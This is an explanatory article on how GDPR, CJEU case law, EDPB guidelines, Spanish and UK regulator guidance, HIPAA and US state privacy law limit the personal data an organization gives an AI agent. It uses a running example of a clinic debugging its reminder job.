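Data protection laws in Europe and the United States generally let an organization give an agent only the personal data needed for a specific purpose. Most of these laws don't cover anonymous data. In Europe, a masked copy of the clinic's patient table rarely counts as anonymous, so the clinic has to treat the copy as patient data, and the company that runs the model usually does too.

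### Purpose and necessity under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law, and the UK kept most of its text after leaving the EU. The GDPR applies to personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. A controller is the organization that decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor is a company that processes it on the controller's behalf. The clinic is a controller, and if it sends patient data to an outside company's model, that company is normally its processor.

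| Provision | Requirement | Design rule for the clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(b), purpose limitation | Collect data for specified purposes and don't use it in incompatible ways | Fix a purpose for each task before the agent gets access |
| Article 5(1)(c), data minimization | Use data that is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" | For the reminder bug, provide birth dates but no diagnoses |
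| Article 25(1), data protection by design | Build protections such as pseudonymization into the system | Enforce limits in the database, not just in the prompt |
| Article 25(2), data protection by default | Unless someone decides otherwise, use only the data each purpose needs | Start every agent with no access to patient tables, and let permissions expire |

Recital 39, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, adds that organizations should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. A clinic that gives its agent the raw table should therefore be able to explain why an invented record wouldn't have worked. But the data must also be "adequate", so the law doesn't require the clinic to mask a row if doing so would hide the cause of the crash.

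A broad purpose weakens all these rules. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* points out that companies tend to choose purposes such as "improving services", for which almost any data could be necessary. The clinic should write "find out why last night's reminder job stopped" instead of "maintain our systems". Webber recommends assessing, before deployment, every field an agent can reach and recording the reasons for granting access.

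### Debugging on copies of customer records

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has ruled on a case much like the clinic's. After a server fault in April 2018, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied the records of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but kept the database for almost 18 months, until an ethical hacker accessed the data of about 320,000 people. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, or about €248,000.

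In October 2022 the court held in *Digi* (Case C-77/21) that a company may copy customer data into a test database to correct errors if this is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. It saw a concrete link between correcting errors and that purpose in Digi's case, because errors in the customer database can disrupt the service that customers pay for. A company must not keep the copy longer than the tests and corrections require.

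The clinic could make the same argument about its reminder job. It should delete the agent's database branches, extracts and saved query results when it closes the bug ticket. But the ruling doesn't permit the clinic to copy the whole table, because the court was asked about purpose and storage time, not how much data the tests needed.

A Norwegian case did concern the amount of data. The Norwegian Confederation of Sport exposed the personal data of 3.2 million people online for 87 days while testing a cloud service. Norway applies the GDPR although it isn't in the EU, and its data protection authority fined the confederation 1.25 million kroner in 2021. The authority found that the confederation could have tested the service with synthetic data or far less personal data. Neither case involved an AI agent, but an organization that gives an agent a copy of production data for testing is in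 the same legal position.

### Is a masked copy still personal data?

Under Article 4(5) of the GDPR, data counts as pseudonymized only if the organization separately stores and protects the key and any other information that would identify people. Such data is still personal under Recital 26 if someone could use that information to identify the people in it. This test covers all the means "reasonably likely" to be used for identification, by the controller or by anyone else.

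In September 2025, the CJEU considered what this means for a recipient without the key in *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the people who commented that Deloitte might receive their data.

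Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarizes the main holdings:

- The comments related to the people who wrote them, because they expressed personal opinions.
- Pseudonymization can make data non-personal for a recipient who cannot re-identify anyone with means reasonably likely to be used.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data, whatever the recipient can do.

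For the clinic, the masked copy remains personal data as long as the clinic has the key or the original table. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, the copy is also personal data for the model's provider if the provider acts on the clinic's behalf, although the second holding might seem to suggest otherwise. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published in July 2026 for public consultation, a processor (a company that acts on a controller's behalf) has to adopt the controller's perspective. In the guidelines' example, a shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for the agency too because the shop can identify the customers.

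The EDPB derives this rule from the purpose of the law. Without the rule, a controller could avoid its obligations by handing the work to someone else. If the clinic instead gave masked records to a research institute that chose its own methods and never returned the data, the clinic would assess identifiability from the institute's perspective.

A clinic that uses an outside model therefore needs a data processing contract with the provider, even if the agent sees only masked rows. The contract should bar the provider from using the rows for its own purposes, such as training. If the provider did so anyway, it would no longer be acting only on the clinic's behalf, and whether it could identify patients itself would matter. The clinic should also name the provider, or at least the type of recipient, in its privacy notice.

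### The dispute over who could identify the person

Under an absolute test, data is personal if anyone can identify the person. Clara Weiss's masked row would be personal data in everyone's hands because the clinic has the key. Under a relative test, whether the row is personal data depends on who holds it and whether they can realistically identify her.

European regulators have moved toward the relative test. The EDPB's draft guidelines on pseudonymization, published in January 2025, took a stricter position. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* explains that under these guidelines, data remains personal if the controller "or someone else" can link it to an individual. After the SRB ruling, the EDPB accepted in its July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymization that the same dataset can be personal for one party and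 anonymous for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the final version will replace regulators' 2014 opinion on anonymization.

The case for the relative test is that a recipient who can't identify anyone poses less risk, and that lighter obligations would encourage organizations to mask data before sharing it. The main worry is that a company that can't identify Clara might sell her row to one that can. The EDPB's version of the test addresses this by treating data as personal for both the company and the recipient if the company is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify people.

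In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a weaker safeguard as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposed definition of personal data, information would not become personal for its holder merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

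The proposal has since lost support. In May 2026, a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, deleted the new definition, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition. The position the Council settled on 21 October keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymization, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

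None of this is law yet. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date for Parliament to settle its position. Parliament, the Council and the Commission must then negotiate. In December 2026 the clinic should therefore apply the existing definition as the court interpreted it in the SRB case.

### Three criteria for anonymity

Data is safe to treat as anonymous if it meets all three criteria in the EDPB's draft. The table applies them to the clinic's 3-anonymous health extract, which contains birth decades, shortened postcodes and diagnoses.

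| Criterion | When data meets it | The clinic's extract |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of values belongs to a single person | Fails, because only one row combines the 1990s, 4021* and asthma |
| No Linkage | Nobody can connect a record with other data about the same person | Fails for the clinic, which can match that row to Ben Okafor's original record |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data | Fails for anyone who also has the staffing plan, because the two extracts together reveal Clara's depression |

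k-anonymity alone doesn't satisfy the draft, because the first criterion applies to every value in the row, including the diagnosis.

Data that fails a criterion can still be anonymous if nobody who might obtain it has realistic means of identifying a person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis, after deleting the original data. Someone who knew those facts about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could identify the patient's row. But the institute's staff never met the patients, no list of participants exists, and the institute considers it extremely unlikely that a leak would reach the patients' friends or relatives. It can therefore argue that nobody who might realistically obtain the table knows who is in it.

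The clinic can't easily make that argument, because its receptionists know who the patients are and it still has the original table. The draft also requires the risk of identification to be insignificant for every person in a dataset. Even if only Clara is identifiable, the clinic has to treat the whole table as personal data unless it handles her row separately.

A clinic that doesn't want to study each recipient can use what the EDPB calls the simplified approach and ask whether anyone could identify a patient. The clinic may then classify some anonymous data as personal, but it is less likely to overlook a risk. The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the EDPB's attention to context but calls the framework too burdensome in practice.

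### How agents affect what is "reasonably likely"

The CJEU disregards a way of identifying someone if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labor, so that the risk of identification appears insignificant in reality. Search agents make disproportionate effort harder to argue, since they have identified some forum users for $1 to $4 each. The EDPB expects agentic AI to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification. It also notes that AI may help gather information from several sources faster, at least when they are public.

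The agent's access to the reception calendar matters more for the clinic's masked table than its access to web search. The draft says that people can use re-identification techniques unintentionally, so it would be relevant if the agent matched the table with the calendar during ordinary analysis, even if nobody asked it to identify a patient.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily make data anonymous either. Under the draft, a technique counts as successful even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset, unless an attacker can't tell which result is correct. But agents can sometimes identify the correct results. In Wen and Li's experiments, most of the names that the best models rated as highly certain were right.

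The draft also limits the reassurances on which the clinic can rely:

- Lack of motivation. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify the patients, because motives can change and identification can happen by accident.
- Legal prohibitions. Organizations can generally assume that people obey the law, but not if there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. Weak enforcement and earlier breaches are examples of such evidence.
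- Contracts. A provider's promise not to identify anyone can support technical protections but doesn't count as a legal prohibition. An instruction in the agent's prompt should count for even less, since it doesn't legally bind anyone.

Under the draft, anonymous data becomes personal data again if the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, so the EDPB recommends periodic reassessment. The clinic could repeat its re-identification test on masked views still in use whenever a much stronger model comes out.

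### Is making synthetic data itself processing?

A clinic that fits a generator to its patient table processes personal data, even if the result is perfectly anonymous. The EDPB's draft confirms that data protection law covers the operations that produce anonymous data. The clinic would process no personal data if a programmer instead wrote a script that invents patients from rules alone.

The clinic therefore needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Because diagnoses are health data, it also needs an exemption from Article 9's general ban on processing such data. The EDPB presumes that the basis and exemption for the original processing still apply if anonymization is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. A clinic that makes synthetic patients to repair its own reminder system has a good case that it meets these conditions. It would need a separate justification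 to sell the synthetic table to an insurer.

The clinic must also tell patients that it uses their data in this way. It should keep a record of how it made and tested the synthetic table, and it should not call the table anonymous if people are still identifiable.

Whether the finished table is personal data depends on what it reveals about real patients. Under the draft, a general finding, such as that hypertension is common among older patients, doesn't make the table personal data, even if it leads someone to guess that Daniel Lindqvist has hypertension. To check whether a conclusion depends on one person, the EDPB suggests making a second version of the data without that person's record. If the conclusion can be drawn only from the version with the record, it relies on that person's data. Differential privacy uses a similar comparison.

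The same check works for the invented leap-day record that the clinic gives its agent. The clinic with six patients would have no reason to make the record without Clara's row, so someone who knows her birthday could conclude that she is probably a patient. In the clinic with 10,000 patients, the job would crash with or without her row, so the record reveals almost nothing about her.

Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that making data synthetic isn't enough to anonymize it under the GDPR. They link each of the regulators' three established risks to an attack that organizations can run as a test:

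| Legal risk | Attack that tests for it |
|---|---|
| Singling out a person | Compare outputs that differ because of one person's record |
| Linking records | Membership inference |
| Inferring facts about a person | Predict an unknown value, such as a diagnosis, from known ones |

In their view, differential privacy can address all three risks in appropriate contexts, but measures of distance to real records are unlikely to meet the legal standard. About half of the leading synthetic data vendors rely on distance measures alone, so a clinic should ask which attacks a vendor tested before accepting its claim of GDPR compliance.

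EU rules also encourage organizations to try synthetic data before using real data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data such as health records to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. The Commission's omnibus proposal moved this rule to a new Article 4a and kept the condition. A separate part of the omnibus that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) also list synthetic data among the ways to comply with data minimization.

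The order of steps in these two texts is a sensible rule for agents, though neither text covers a clinic fixing its reminder job. The clinic should try invented records first, and release real ones only after noting why the invented ones failed.

### What regulators have said about agents

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published detailed guidance on agents in February 2026. It treats an outside service as a processor if the service receives personal data from an agent to help with the controller's task. If a clinic's agent sends patient data to a language model, a translation service and a storage service, the clinic may have three processors to check. An insurer that receives a bill from the agent has a different relationship with the clinic, because it uses the data for its own purposes.

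The AEPD applies data minimization to each operation as well as to the whole task. An agent needs the recipient's name to send an email but not to check its grammar, and it can send the email without analyzing the text. For the clinic's bug, the agent needs a date to reproduce the crash, but it can open a ticket without knowing which patient the date belongs to.

Instead of masking data, an organization can sometimes have its agent request only the answer it needs. For example, the AEPD suggests that an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list ask the organizer about that one employee, rather than download the list and see every other guest. The clinic could similarly give its agent a tool that reports whether a patient is due for a check-up without returning the patient's record.

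The guidance also covers data that an agent keeps or passes on:

- Organizations can separate an agent's memory by purpose, case and user, so that data from one job doesn't turn up in another.
- They can filter personal data between the agent's steps, for example with a small language model.
- They need to check their logs. A model that serves many purposes can accumulate prompts about many people there, and the risk is greater if an outside company runs it.
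- They must design memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights. If Clara asks for a copy of her data, the clinic may have to search the agent's notes as well as the patient table.

The AEPD advises starting with lower-risk tasks and choosing protections for which there is evidence, rather than stacking up measures for show.

The UK regulator, the ICO, published a shorter report on agents in January 2026. It warns about purposes that are too broad, agents that process more personal data than they need, and agents connected to databases their tasks don't require. Organizations remain responsible for the agents they use. The ICO stresses that design choices, such as which data and tools an agent can access, affect how the law applies. Inside Privacy notes that the report is explicitly not formal guidance, but the principles it discusses are already binding under UK law.

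### Health data in the United States

If the clinic were in the United States, its main privacy law would be HIPAA, which covers most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires them to make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only the patient data needed for the purpose. The standard doesn't apply when a clinic sends records to another provider for treatment, but it does apply when a clinic uses patient data to fix software.

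A clinic must also identify which members of its workforce need access to which categories of data. It can do the same for agents by giving each one an account for a defined job. If an outside company's model handles patient data, the clinic needs a contract, called a business associate agreement, with that company.

HIPAA no longer protects data once the clinic has de-identified it by one of two routes:

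1. Safe Harbor. Besides removing the listed identifiers, the clinic must not actually know that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.
2. Expert determination. A qualified expert finds that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is very small, taking into account other reasonably available information, and documents the analysis.

Both routes make anonymity easier to establish than the EDPB's draft does. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining de-identification* that the point of de-identification "is legal rather than technical". A dataset can meet the Safe Harbor standard and still be personal data in Europe.

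The Safe Harbor route removes the day and month of birth, which the agent needs to find the clinic's bug. An expert might approve a view of the data that keeps them, and would find that easier for a clinic with 10,000 patients than for one with six.

The clinic could also use a limited data set, which leaves out names, phone numbers and other direct identifiers but may keep birth dates and postcodes. HIPAA allows this for healthcare operations, research and public health if the recipient signs a data use agreement. HIPAA still protects this data, so the agent's logs and memory need the same care as other patient records.

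HIPAA lets the clinic replace Clara's name in de-identified data with a code such as P-7731, as long as it doesn't derive the code from information about her and doesn't share the key. A random code qualifies, but one computed from her phone number doesn't. HIPAA also expressly allows a clinic to use patient records to make de-identified data, so a US clinic doesn't need separate permission from patients.

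### California, Maryland and payment cards

Many US states have general privacy laws, but these mostly exempt data that HIPAA covers. They matter more to an online shop that lets an agent read its customers' orders.

| Rule | Main limit | Design rule for a shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Collection, use, retention and sharing must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the original purpose or a compatible disclosed one | Compare each agent task with what the shop told its customers |
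| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a product or service that the customer requested, and use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary for it | Block sensitive fields unless the requested service can't work without them |
| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) | No live card numbers in test systems, unless those systems have the full protection that the standard requires for card data | Give the agent test card numbers |

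Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025 and has covered processing since April 2026, leaves companies less room than California's to define their purposes broadly. A shop in California can rely on a purpose it disclosed, within the limits of what customers reasonably expect. In Maryland, what the shop may collect depends on the service the customer requested. Fixing a failed checkout clearly helps provide that service, but training an agent on old orders would be harder to justify.

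California also prohibits anyone, with a few exceptions, from trying to re-identify patient data that has been de-identified under HIPAA. One exception allows a contractor to test how well the de-identification works. A company that uses an agent to try to re-identify its own masked patient data should therefore first have a contract that covers the test.

PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a law. Card companies and banks enforce it through contracts, including outside the United States. It is unusually explicit about test systems, whereas the privacy laws leave organizations to work out what is necessary. If a bug appears only with a real card number, the shop has to protect the test system as strictly as its live payment system. The agent's context and logs then need the same protection, including at the company that runs the model.
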